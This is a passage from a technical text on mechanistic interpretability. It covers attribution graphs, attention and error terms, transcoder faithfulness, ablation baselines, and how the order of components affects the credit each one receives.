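The second step therefore builds a local replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. At every layer and position, the researchers add an error term, $m^l - \hat m^l$, equal to the real MLP output minus the reconstruction. They also hold all attention weights and normalization scales at the values the original model produced. The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

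With these values held fixed, an attention head becomes a linear map. Its output at position $q$ is

$$\sum_k \alpha_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, \frac{r_k}{\rho_k},$$

where $\alpha_{qk}$ is the attention weight on position $k$, $\rho_k$ is the normalization scale there, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's learned map from what it reads to what it writes. Doubling the stream $r_k$ now doubles what the head copies from it. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. The credit, or edge, from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is then the source's activation times a constant weight, and the target's input before the threshold is the sum of its edges:

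$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad \mathrm{input}_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum over all routes from $s$ to $t$ that run through attention heads and the residual stream without passing through another feature. The sources include the token embeddings and the error terms, and the targets include the output logits. Heads aren't nodes in the graph, so the credit that direct logit attribution would give to a head goes to whatever the head copied.

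Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Features for "Digital" have positive edges to features that promote a D in the right place, and these features have edges to others that promote "DAG" as a whole.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. To do so, they take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node to sum to 1, and then measure each node's influence on the output over all paths. Because the absolute values remove the signs, a feature that lowers the logit can have as much influence as one that raises it, so influence isn't additive credit in the sense of the earlier sections.

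### A feature that only redirects attention

The toy model shows what fixed attention leaves out. Suppose component A is an attention head that can attend to two earlier positions. With full attention weight on the first, it would copy $(4, 0)$, and with full weight on the second, it would copy nothing. Its attention scores for the two positions are $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 3/4 and 1/4. A therefore writes $\tfrac{3}{4}(4, 0) = (3, 0)$, as before.

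Now suppose the whole score of 1.1 comes from a feature F at the first position, and the head doesn't copy the direction of F's vector. Without F, both scores would be 0 and both weights 1/2, so A would write $(2, 0)$. The stream would be $(2, 4)$, with length 4.47, and the logit would fall from 0.6 to about 0.45.

Removing F would reduce the logit by a quarter of its value, but F's edge to the logit is zero. Because the attention weight is held at 3/4, F could contribute only through the content that the head copies, and the head copies none of F's vector. The feature that supplied the $(4, 0)$ receives all the credit, 0.6.

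Fixing the scale hides effects like component B's, as in direct logit attribution, but at every layer. Ameisen and colleagues mention a conjecture that later layers weaken old information by writing longer vectors, which increases the scale. If so, an attribution graph doesn't show this weakening as negative edges.

In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention. The problem is clearer with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the edges lead from the letter B to the answer "B" and leave out the step that picked out 1945. Ameisen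 and colleagues found many prompts for which such omissions made their graphs "essentially useless".

### Attributing the attention scores

Four months later, many of the same researchers published an extension. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the attention score before the softmax. The score is a product of two linear readings of the stream, one at the position that attends (the query) and one at the position it attends to (the key). If the streams at these positions are sums of vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$, the score is a sum over pairs:

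$$\mathrm{score}(q, k) = \sum_{i,j} u_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, v_j,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a learned matrix for the head. Some of the vectors stand for biases and reconstruction errors. Credit now goes to pairs of features, because neither member of a pair has an effect on the score without the other.

In the toy example, this method would assign the 1.1 to F together with whatever the last position contributed. That explains the head's score for the first position, but it isn't a share of the 0.6, because the softmax weight for one position also depends on the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method lists the contributions at every position, but a person still has to find the ones that kept the head from attending elsewhere.

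They also wanted to know which heads carried each edge. The number of paths through successive heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. So they described the residual stream at each layer with sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a vector from itself using a dictionary of features, and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. This meant giving up linearity in the MLP layers, so credit that passes through one is now a gradient estimate, which may hold only very close to the prompt in question.

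The extension fixed the "Aunt Sally" graph. The responsible heads matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle on the "Sally" token with features at the second "Aunt". When the researchers removed the name features from the score calculation in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead. For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that attend to "correct answer" features on the correct option. Error terms hid most of the computation that produced those features.

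In another example, Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when "yellow" was changed to "red". In both cases the edges came from broadly similar features on the word "banana", but different heads carried them. One set attended to "banana" when the color fit and another when it didn't. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the heads' query input was enough to flip the answer to "No".

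Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, instead changed the model by training GPT-2 further with a penalty on the number of attention connections. Only 0.22% of the connections remained active, while the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. They calculated each head's credit for an edge by cutting the head and subtracting the edge's remaining weight from its original weight. A route through two heads counts toward both, so the credits may not add up to the edge's weight. Over ten graphs, explaining 90% of the credit took 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads. As with the versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, the simpler explanation describes the retrained model rather than ordinary GPT-2.

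A third approach replaces attention with learned features too. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, could draw such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs use a method from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, each attention node comes with a list of the query and key features that contributed most to its attention.

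Many applications to other models still hold attention fixed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does so for Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts both images and text. *DifFRACT* (2026) does so for the image generator FLUX.1 and notes that its graphs therefore explain where information flows but "not why the model attends where it does". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects in such a graph are exact only when the features' influence on attention patterns is excluded. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes the method with attention patterns and scales held fixed.

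### How much of the credit ends in error terms

An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so credit that reaches it can't be traced any further. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much credit is lost this way with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens; the rest starts in error terms. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the average share of a node's input that comes from something other than an error term, with more weight given to influential nodes.

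For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", with the answer "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. So 39% of the influence started in error terms, even with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model. When each layer had its own transcoder, the replacement score was only 0.37, although completeness was almost the same at 0.78. Pruning reduces the scores further. On another acronym prompt, pruning at the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70.

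The loss can be much worse on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had set off the refusal. Safety researchers are particularly interested in prompts like this one.

Newer transcoders still leave much of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. The one that Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained for Qwen3-8B in *Cross-Layer TopK* left 27% unexplained. With the same number of active features in each layer, the unexplained share was over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder shift active features toward the harder layers improved those layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, though the graphs scored higher on replacement and completeness.

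### How well perturbations agreed with the graphs

A graph can also be used to predict what happens when a feature changes. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how the later features responded. The size of the response had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Influence over all paths predicted effects on the model's output better than the direct edges alone did.

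In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how the models' internal states shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The shifts differed substantially more over further layers, especially in size. The researchers suspect that the sizes differed because the local replacement model doesn't recompute its normalization scales.

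These tests held attention fixed in the original model as well, so they couldn't reveal the effects the graphs leave out. If we delete F from the toy model but keep the attention weight at 3/4, the logit stays at 0.6, and the experiment appears to confirm that F doesn't matter. Ameisen and colleagues also note that under fixed attention, an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because both depend on the same linear weights. The experiments are informative when they test whether effects continue as predicted through a chain of features.

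The case studies in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" usually perturbed whole groups of features, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect. This tests the direction of an effect better than its size. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

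### Whether the features match the model's own steps

Even without error terms, the credits would depend on which features the transcoder learned. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that many features were near copies of single MLP neurons. These copies accounted for about half of all feature activity in late layers. Most of the other features changed from one training run to the next. Of about 32,000 features in one dictionary, only 9,800 had a close match in a second run, and those made up 29.6% of the activity. Two equally well-trained transcoders can therefore divide the same logit among different features.

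Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how a small change in the input affected the transcoder and the real MLP layer. The responses agreed mainly where the features were copies of neurons. This is a problem for attribution graphs because their edges are built from these local responses. Low reconstruction error was also not a reliable sign of a good substitute. Keeping only the most active neurons and adding a trained linear correction brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than using transcoders did, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

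Cross-layer features can also skip steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues consider this easier to read, but acknowledge that it may hide a real interaction in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen one another. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small logical model whose true computation is known. The transcoder rewrote a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps, which common sparsity penalties can favour. The output was still right, but the graph gave no credit to the intermediate steps that produced it.

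## Choosing what a component is compared with

Removing component B from the toy model meant replacing its vector with zeros, but nothing in the model makes zero the right replacement. A researcher could just as well compare B's output with its output on a typical prompt, and the result can be quite different.

Keep A at $(3, 0)$ and let B's baseline be $(0, b)$. B's direct effect on the logit is then

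$$\mathrm{DE}_B(b) = \frac{3}{5} - \frac{3}{\sqrt{9 + b^2}}.$$

With a baseline of zero this gives $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, as before. Now suppose that B usually writes $(0, 6)$, and we use that as the baseline instead. With that baseline, the stream would have length $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and the logit would be about 0.45, so B's effect is about +0.15. The sign reverses even though the model, the prompt and B's output are the same. B lengthens the stream, which lowers the logit compared with no output. But on this prompt B lengthens the stream less than usual, so the logit is higher than with B's usual output.

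Fixed-scale credits depend on the baseline too. If A writes $(5, 0)$ on average, its credit relative to that average is $(3 - 5)/5 = -0.4$ instead of 0.6.

### Five kinds of baseline

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe the main options, including one of their own, the optimized constant.

| Baseline | What replaces the component's output | Question |
|---|---|---|
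| Zero | A vector of zeros | What if the component wrote nothing? |
| Mean | Its average output over a set of prompts | What does its response to this prompt add to its usual output? |
| Resampled value | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | What if it had responded to some other prompt? |
| Matched counterfactual | Its output on a copy of the prompt with one thing changed | How much does that one change matter through this component? |
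| Optimized constant | The fixed vector that harms the model's predictions least | How well could the model do without this component's information about the prompt? |

Zero ablation removes a component's average output, while mean ablation keeps it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when models learn to reason, splits a head's output on prompt $x$ into a mean and a deviation, $c_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, so it has no effect on a head that adds the same vector on every prompt, however much the model relies on that vector.

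Mean and resample ablation can disagree even when the resampled values average to the value used in mean ablation. Suppose B writes $(0, 2)$ on half of the other prompts and $(0, 6)$ on the rest. The mean is $(0, 4)$, which is exactly what B wrote on our prompt, so mean ablation changes nothing. Resampling gives a logit of 0.83 half the time and 0.45 the other half, or 0.64 on average, so B's average effect is −0.04. The two methods differ here because the logit isn't a linear function of B's output.

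A matched counterfactual is usually the most specific comparison. For example, Wang and colleagues' sentences with three unrelated names remove the repeated name but keep the grammar the same. Someone has to design such a pair for each task, and broad behaviours may have no suitable pair. Li and Janson add that the replacement value still depends on the original prompt, so it can leak useful information about that prompt. The other four baselines can't leak information this way.

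The optimized constant comes from training. If $M(X)$ is the model's prediction on a prompt $X$ from the task, $M_i(X, a)$ its prediction with component $i$'s output set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that measures how far apart the two are, then

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_i(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

No baseline that ignores the prompt can do less damage than the best constant. A resampled value, for instance, is a constant chosen at random, so its average loss can't be lower than the best constant's.

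### States the model never enters

A replacement can harm a prediction by deleting information that later components use, or by inserting misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. Researchers who want to know what a component contributes usually want to measure the effect of the deletion. The optimized constant also carries no information about the particular prompt, so any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

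Li and Janson found that the extra damage is large for the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, the loss with the optimized constant was 11.1% of the loss with zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss with resampling and 33.0% of the loss with mean ablation. So about nine tenths of the loss that zero ablation measured for a typical component came from the zeros themselves. The optimized constant is also biased, because it is trained on prompts for one task and can supply whatever helps on all those prompts, such as a push toward answering with a name.

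Spoofing can also reverse the sign of a component's credit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring one component at a time. One adds random noise to the embedding of a key word, and the other swaps the word for a similar one. In GPT-2 small, head 0.10 helps with indirect object identification by signalling that a name has appeared twice, but it seemed to hurt the model when the prompt was corrupted with noise instead of a swap. This may be because the noise largely removed the head's usual attention pattern. Embeddings like that probably never occurred in training, so the experiment with noise measured how the head behaves when it isn't working normally.

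Using values from real runs can still produce unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a geometric argument. Suppose a model's natural states all lie inside a circle of radius 1, and that $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 0.9)$ are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives $(0.9, 0.9)$, which has a length of 1.27 and so lies outside the circle. The paper proves that exhaustive patching of this kind is certain to produce unnatural states, and finds them across several common interventions.

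These states don't always distort the result, because later components may not read the unusual part. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score text to train other models, tries to separate harmless cases from harmful ones. It fits a normal distribution to each component's ordinary outputs and flags a patched value whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean exceeds 2. This distance is measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations. If a flagged patch causes at least 10% of the original difference between the runs, the library labels it harmful.

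Both thresholds are questionable. In $d$ dimensions, an ordinary draw from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{d}$ from the mean by this measure, or about 28 for a vector of 768 entries, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything unless the distance is rescaled. And patching an important component should have a large effect, so size alone can't show that an effect is spurious. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses the problem more directly by building cases where the harmful interventions are known and scoring detectors against them. It also cites earlier work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, which showed that patching estimates contain interaction effects that grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. A baseline close to the original value is therefore safer in this respect.

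### What matched prompts hide

Patching with a close baseline, by contrast, can't locate components that do the same thing in both runs. For example, patching between the Colosseum and Eiffel Tower prompts can locate components that carry the landmark's identity, but not those that recognize a question about a place, because both prompts contain one.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show that whether a connection seems necessary can depend on what replaces its contents. They studied a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because a compiler had produced its weights from a program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input of a given length, so resampling replaces this information with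 an identical copy and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the information and shows that the model needs it. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation result as correct and concluded that three automatic search methods were imperfect, but those methods used resampling or approximations to it. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct answer by resampling and made all three methods search over connections, each recovered it perfectly.

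Replacement values can leave in place the information a researcher meant to remove. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies a transformer that proposes formulas to fit data. As a check, the paper patches all components at once, which should stop the model from predicting the operator under study. With resampled values, the model still predicted the sine operator well, and with matched swaps, it still predicted every operator tested. Under such a baseline, finding no effect for a single head would be weak evidence that the head is unimportant, because replacing all the components also had little effect.

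Gao and Gao ran into a similar problem when they tested whether 79 attention heads of Qwen3-4B were enough for in-context learning. They first replaced the other heads' outputs with those from the next row of their dataset, which happened to hold the same sentences with a different pair of labels. On prompts with symbols as labels, the 79 heads seemed to exceed the full model's margin of 0.55 nats by 0.49 nats. With a properly matched replacement, they fell 0.28 nats short of it, so the apparent success had come from the replacement prompt.

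### Experiments that change only the baseline

The effect on published conclusions varies a great deal. In the same 2023 paper, Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts to locate the MLP layers that matter for recall in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as evidence of where the model retrieves facts, but the peak was barely visible with matched prompts. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise, although matched prompts gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

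Li and Janson ranked the components of GPT-2 small by the loss each type of ablation caused, and correlated each ranking with the one from matched prompts. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for the optimized constant. Matched prompts aren't a neutral standard, so these figures measure agreement rather than accuracy. Still, a researcher who listed the top heads under zero ablation would get a different list from one who used matched prompts.

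Researchers often collect the top components and the connections between them into a circuit, the part of the model they think produces a behaviour. They test it by replacing everything outside the circuit with baseline values and measuring how much of the model's score remains. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification kept 87% of the logit difference when they replaced the rest of the model with average values. Miller and colleagues got systematically lower scores with resampled values. When they also varied other details, such as whether to replace whole components or single connections, some scores rose above 100% and others fell below zero.

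Gao and Gao offer an explanation for part of the gap between mean and resampled values. When the labels were ordinary words, their circuits scored 0.5 to 0.9 nats lower with resampled values than with mean values. In half the cases, the correct answer to the replacement prompt is the other label, so heads outside the circuit supply evidence for the wrong answer. Averaging over many prompts mostly cancels this evidence. When the labels were symbols, those heads carried little evidence either way, and the circuits scored no lower with resampled values than with mean values.

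A newer test on GPT-2 small suggests that the baseline may matter less than which components a researcher ablates together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup heads, which take over when the main name-mover heads are removed. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 at identifying the backups under zero ablation, 0.691 under resampling and 0.753 under mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by their effect after other components had been ablated scored 0.941 or higher with every baseline.

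Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used three baselines to decide whether a small effect was real. They studied how models copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They extracted separate circuits for rarer and more common words from five Pythia models, and the circuits looked different. To find out whether the differences mattered, they added the connections found only in one group's circuit to a core that all the circuits shared. If the circuits were specialized, the added connections should have helped most with that group's words. The table gives this advantage in percentage points of accuracy, calculated from the published averages.

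| Model | Resampled | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-160m | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-410m | 1.6 | −0.1 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1b | 2.8 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

The advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation, and it almost disappeared under zero ablation. Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling produced it, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. In the three largest models, zero ablation did so much damage that adding the connections raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, against 45 to 76 points under resampling, so there was hardly any advantage to detect. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in those models was larger than under resampling, but too uncertain to be statistically significant. Their broader finding, that connections found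 for one group of words help the other groups nearly as much, is better supported, because the advantage was small compared with the total gain under resampling.

The baseline can also change which attribution methods look best, so a benchmark ranking made with one baseline may not hold for another. MIB, a public benchmark for interpretability methods, evaluates circuits with counterfactual inputs. Its 2025 contest, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), used a fixed counterfactual for each test item to keep scores comparable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reran such tests with zeros in place of the counterfactual values, and gradient-based methods that had been strong did much worse.

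Other experiments found little difference between baselines. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) ablated circuits for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and measured how much removing each circuit hurt each task. Across the 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from examples to give sums one too high. Ablating a set of heads made it return to ordinary addition on every test item, whether the baseline was zero,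 a mean or a value specific to the item.

Most of these experiments chose the components first and varied the baseline afterwards. They show that removing an important set does similar damage whichever baseline is used, which is easier to achieve than getting different baselines to select the same components. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) instead repeated the search with four kinds of counterfactual for ESM-3, a model of protein sequences. The choice of counterfactual changed the size of the circuits more than it changed the mechanism they seemed to implement.

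*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) helps explain why the results conflict. It ablated the units most responsive to grammar in seven models and correlated the accuracy drops from zero ablation with those from mean ablation. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models with high correlations, the average activation was nearly zero, so the two baselines were almost the same. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero. Agreement between zero and mean ablation in a model like Llama is therefore weak evidence that a finding would hold under a very different baseline. Much of the evidence for large disagreements comes from GPT-2, where the two baselines are unusually far apart.

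### A baseline chosen for consistency

In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) chose a baseline for a different reason. They wanted credits calculated in two steps, through attention and then through the MLP, to agree with credits calculated for the whole layer at once. They used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, often zero, to the actual input ("What the Shapley and integrated-gradients axioms guarantee").

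For each token $j$, the method estimates what share of its new vector came from each token $i$ in the layer's input. The two-step version multiplies token $i$'s share of each head's output by that head's share of the layer's output, and adds the products over heads:

$$\hat{s}_{i \to j} = \sum_h s^{\mathrm{att}}_{i \to (h, j)}\; s^{\mathrm{mlp}}_{h \to j}.$$

Normalization makes the shares add up to 1 in both versions, so the totals agree automatically. The individual shares may not.

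Suzuki and colleagues tried two main baselines for the attention step. One replaces every token's vector with zeros. The other replaces every token's vector with that of token $j$. Because all the vectors are then identical, a head's weighted average doesn't depend on its attention weights, and its output is what it would copy from token $j$. The baseline for the MLP step can be either this output, so that both steps start from the same point, or a zero vector.

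On 1,700 sentences and BERT-base, an older 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, the closest match came from using token $j$ as the baseline for both attention and the whole layer. The average distance between the two sets of shares was 0.214, and replacing the inherited MLP baseline with zero changed it by at most 0.001. With zero as the whole-layer baseline, the smallest average distance was 0.769. Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing 0.214 with 0.769, because changing the whole layer's baseline also changes the target that the two-step version has to match.

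Some of the agreement also comes from the choice of baseline. If token $j$ is its own baseline, nothing about it changes along the path, so both versions give it zero credit for its own new vector. When Suzuki and colleagues used the zero-baseline result to estimate the missing credit for only the two-step version, the distance rose to 0.239. Consistency helps trace credit through a layer without contradictions, but it doesn't show that a sentence made of copies of one token is a meaningful comparison. Suzuki and colleagues also didn't test the credits by ablating anything.

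### When naming the baseline is enough

A common reply is that the baseline is part of the question, so different baselines should give different answers. Miller and colleagues take this view, arguing that researchers should use zero ablation if they want to include the mechanism that makes GPT-2 answer with a name, and mean ablation if they take that for granted. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies the idea to multiple-choice questions, noting that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task". It uses one counterfactual that swaps the letter of the correct answer and another that swaps its content, because choosing an answer and finding its letter are different steps. Economists face a similar choice when they pick a reference group for a wage gap ("The same dispute in the economics of wage gaps").

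The purpose of an analysis is enough to justify a baseline when it determines which comparison to make and the claim stays within that purpose. If an engineer plans to delete a head to make a model smaller, zero is the right baseline, even if the resulting state is unnatural, because the smaller model will run in that state. If a researcher wants to know whether a head carries a landmark's identity, the right comparison is a prompt about another landmark, but it is usable only if patching every component at once changes the model's answer.

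A claim that mentions no comparison, such as "these are the ten most important heads" or "the model doesn't use this component", needs support from several baselines that differ substantially in that model, so naming the baseline isn't enough. Naming it also doesn't help when the measured effect comes from a broken internal state, as with GPT-2's head 0.10 under noise, because the experiment then doesn't address the researcher's question, even if the question was reasonable.

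For a component as simple as B, a researcher doesn't have to choose one baseline. The formula for $\mathrm{DE}_B(b)$ gives the effect for every baseline along B's direction. The effect is negative when $b$ is between 0 and 4, zero at 4 and positive above that, because the logit falls steadily as B writes more. Each ablation measures the effect at a single value of $b$ ("Components that erase, oppose or replace one another"). By reporting several values, a researcher can describe how B affects the logit without having to call B helpful or harmful.

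## Why the order in which components are added changes their credit

A baseline fixes where a comparison starts, but with more than one component, the researcher must also decide how to get from there to the model's actual state. In the toy model, if the baseline is an empty stream, its normalized value is undefined (zero divided by zero), so we set the logit there to 0 by convention.

If we add A first, the stream becomes $(3, 0)$ and the logit rises to 1, so A gets a credit of 1. Adding B then makes the stream $(3, 4)$ and lowers the logit to 0.6, so B gets a credit of −0.4. If we add B first, the stream becomes $(0, 4)$ and the logit stays at 0, so B gets no credit. Adding A then raises the logit to 0.6, so A gets a credit of 0.6.

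| Order | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Both orders satisfy completeness, the property that the credits add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. We therefore can't use completeness to choose between the orders.

The two rows differ because of an interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. If $v(S)$ is the logit when only the components in the set $S$ are present, the interaction between A and B is

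$$v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing) = 0.6 - 1 - 0 + 0 = -0.4.$$

Each component gets the credit it would get alone, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. The component added second also gets the whole interaction.

This also explains why the direct effects of A and B, 0.6 and −0.4, add up to only 0.2. Removing one component from the full stream measures its credit when it is added last, so both effects include the interaction and their sum counts it twice. Measuring each component by itself leaves the interaction out, and the sum is then 1.

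### More than two components

With more components, there is an interaction for every pair, every triple and so on. Inclusion and exclusion over subsets defines them all:

$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T| - |R|}\, v(R), \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T).$$

The left formula defines $I(T)$ as the joint output of the components in $T$ minus everything already accounted for by smaller groups of them. The right formula recovers any output by adding these terms. When components are added in a given order, the credit for each $I(T)$ goes to whichever member of $T$ is added last.

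For example, we can add back the third component, C, which copies the existing stream, $(3, 4)$. The solo credits of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0.6. The pair terms are −0.40 for A and B, −0.77 for A and C, and −0.25 for B and C, and the triple term is +0.42. All seven terms add up to the full logit of 0.6. C's credit is 0.6 if it comes first, −0.17 if it follows only A, 0.35 if it follows only B, and 0 if it comes last.

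A component's credit depends on which others are already present, so with $n$ components it can take up to $2^{n-1}$ values. For one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the maximum is about $10^{43}$ values. Researchers can average over orders to get a single number ("What the Shapley and integrated-gradients axioms guarantee"). Economists have the same difficulty when they explain a wage gap one characteristic at a time ("The same dispute in the economics of wage gaps").

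Most of the terms may be too small to matter. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate a closely related expansion from a limited number of runs. They found that about 200 terms were enough to describe how a model's output depended on the words of a film review or the parts of a captioned image. They also applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off random combinations of heads in three layers at a time and recording the model's accuracy on history questions. When they used an estimate that included interactions to choose which heads to remove, the model stayed more accurate than when they used a purely additive estimate.

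### Continuous routes

Components can also grow gradually and at the same time. Let $f(s, t)$ be the logit when A writes a fraction $s$ of its vector and B a fraction $t$ of its own. Along any smooth route, the credits are

$$\mathrm{credit}_A = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial s}\, ds, \qquad \mathrm{credit}_B = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial t}\, dt.$$

For a smooth function, the gradient theorem guarantees that the credits for A and B add up to the change in $f$ between the endpoints, whatever the route, but each credit can depend on the route. If one route adds all of A before B and another adds all of B before A, A's credit differs between them by the integral of $\partial^2 f / \partial s\, \partial t$ over the rectangle between the routes, which equals the interaction. The credits are the same for every route only if this mixed derivative is zero throughout, which means that $f$ is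 a function of $s$ plus a function of $t$.

The toy logit jumps from 0 to 1 when any amount of A is added to the empty stream, so it isn't smooth there. To avoid the jump, we can start both components at a tenth of their final size, with the stream at $(0.3, 0.4)$. The logit depends only on the stream's direction, so it already has its final value of 0.6, and the credits must add up to zero.

| Route | A | B |
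|---|---|---|
| A grows first, then B | 0.39 | −0.39 |
| B grows first, then A | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| Both grow in proportion | 0.88 | −0.88 |

The proportional route is a straight line, and its credits are larger than those from either order. Starting from a hundredth of the final size would double the proportional route's credits to ±1.77, and they keep growing as the starting point approaches zero.

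### Whether layer order is the natural order

A transformer runs its layers in a fixed sequence, so the order in which it computes its components seems the right order in which to add them. It is the only order in which every partial stream is one that existed during the run.

Layer order doesn't rank heads in the same layer, because they all add their outputs at the same time. The heads in a 12-head layer can be added in about 479 million different orders. Butler and colleagues found that interactions, particularly those within a layer, accounted for much more of the variation in accuracy in layers 30 to 32 of Llama than in layers 1 to 3. Layer order doesn't determine how to divide the credit for interactions within a layer.

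The model also computes logits only from the complete stream. If A is in layer 1 of the toy model and B is in layer 2, the stream is $(3, 0)$ after A writes and before B does, but the logit of 1 is hypothetical. B lowers the logit only because A has already written along the readout direction, so the drop of 0.4 depends on both components, even though B comes later.

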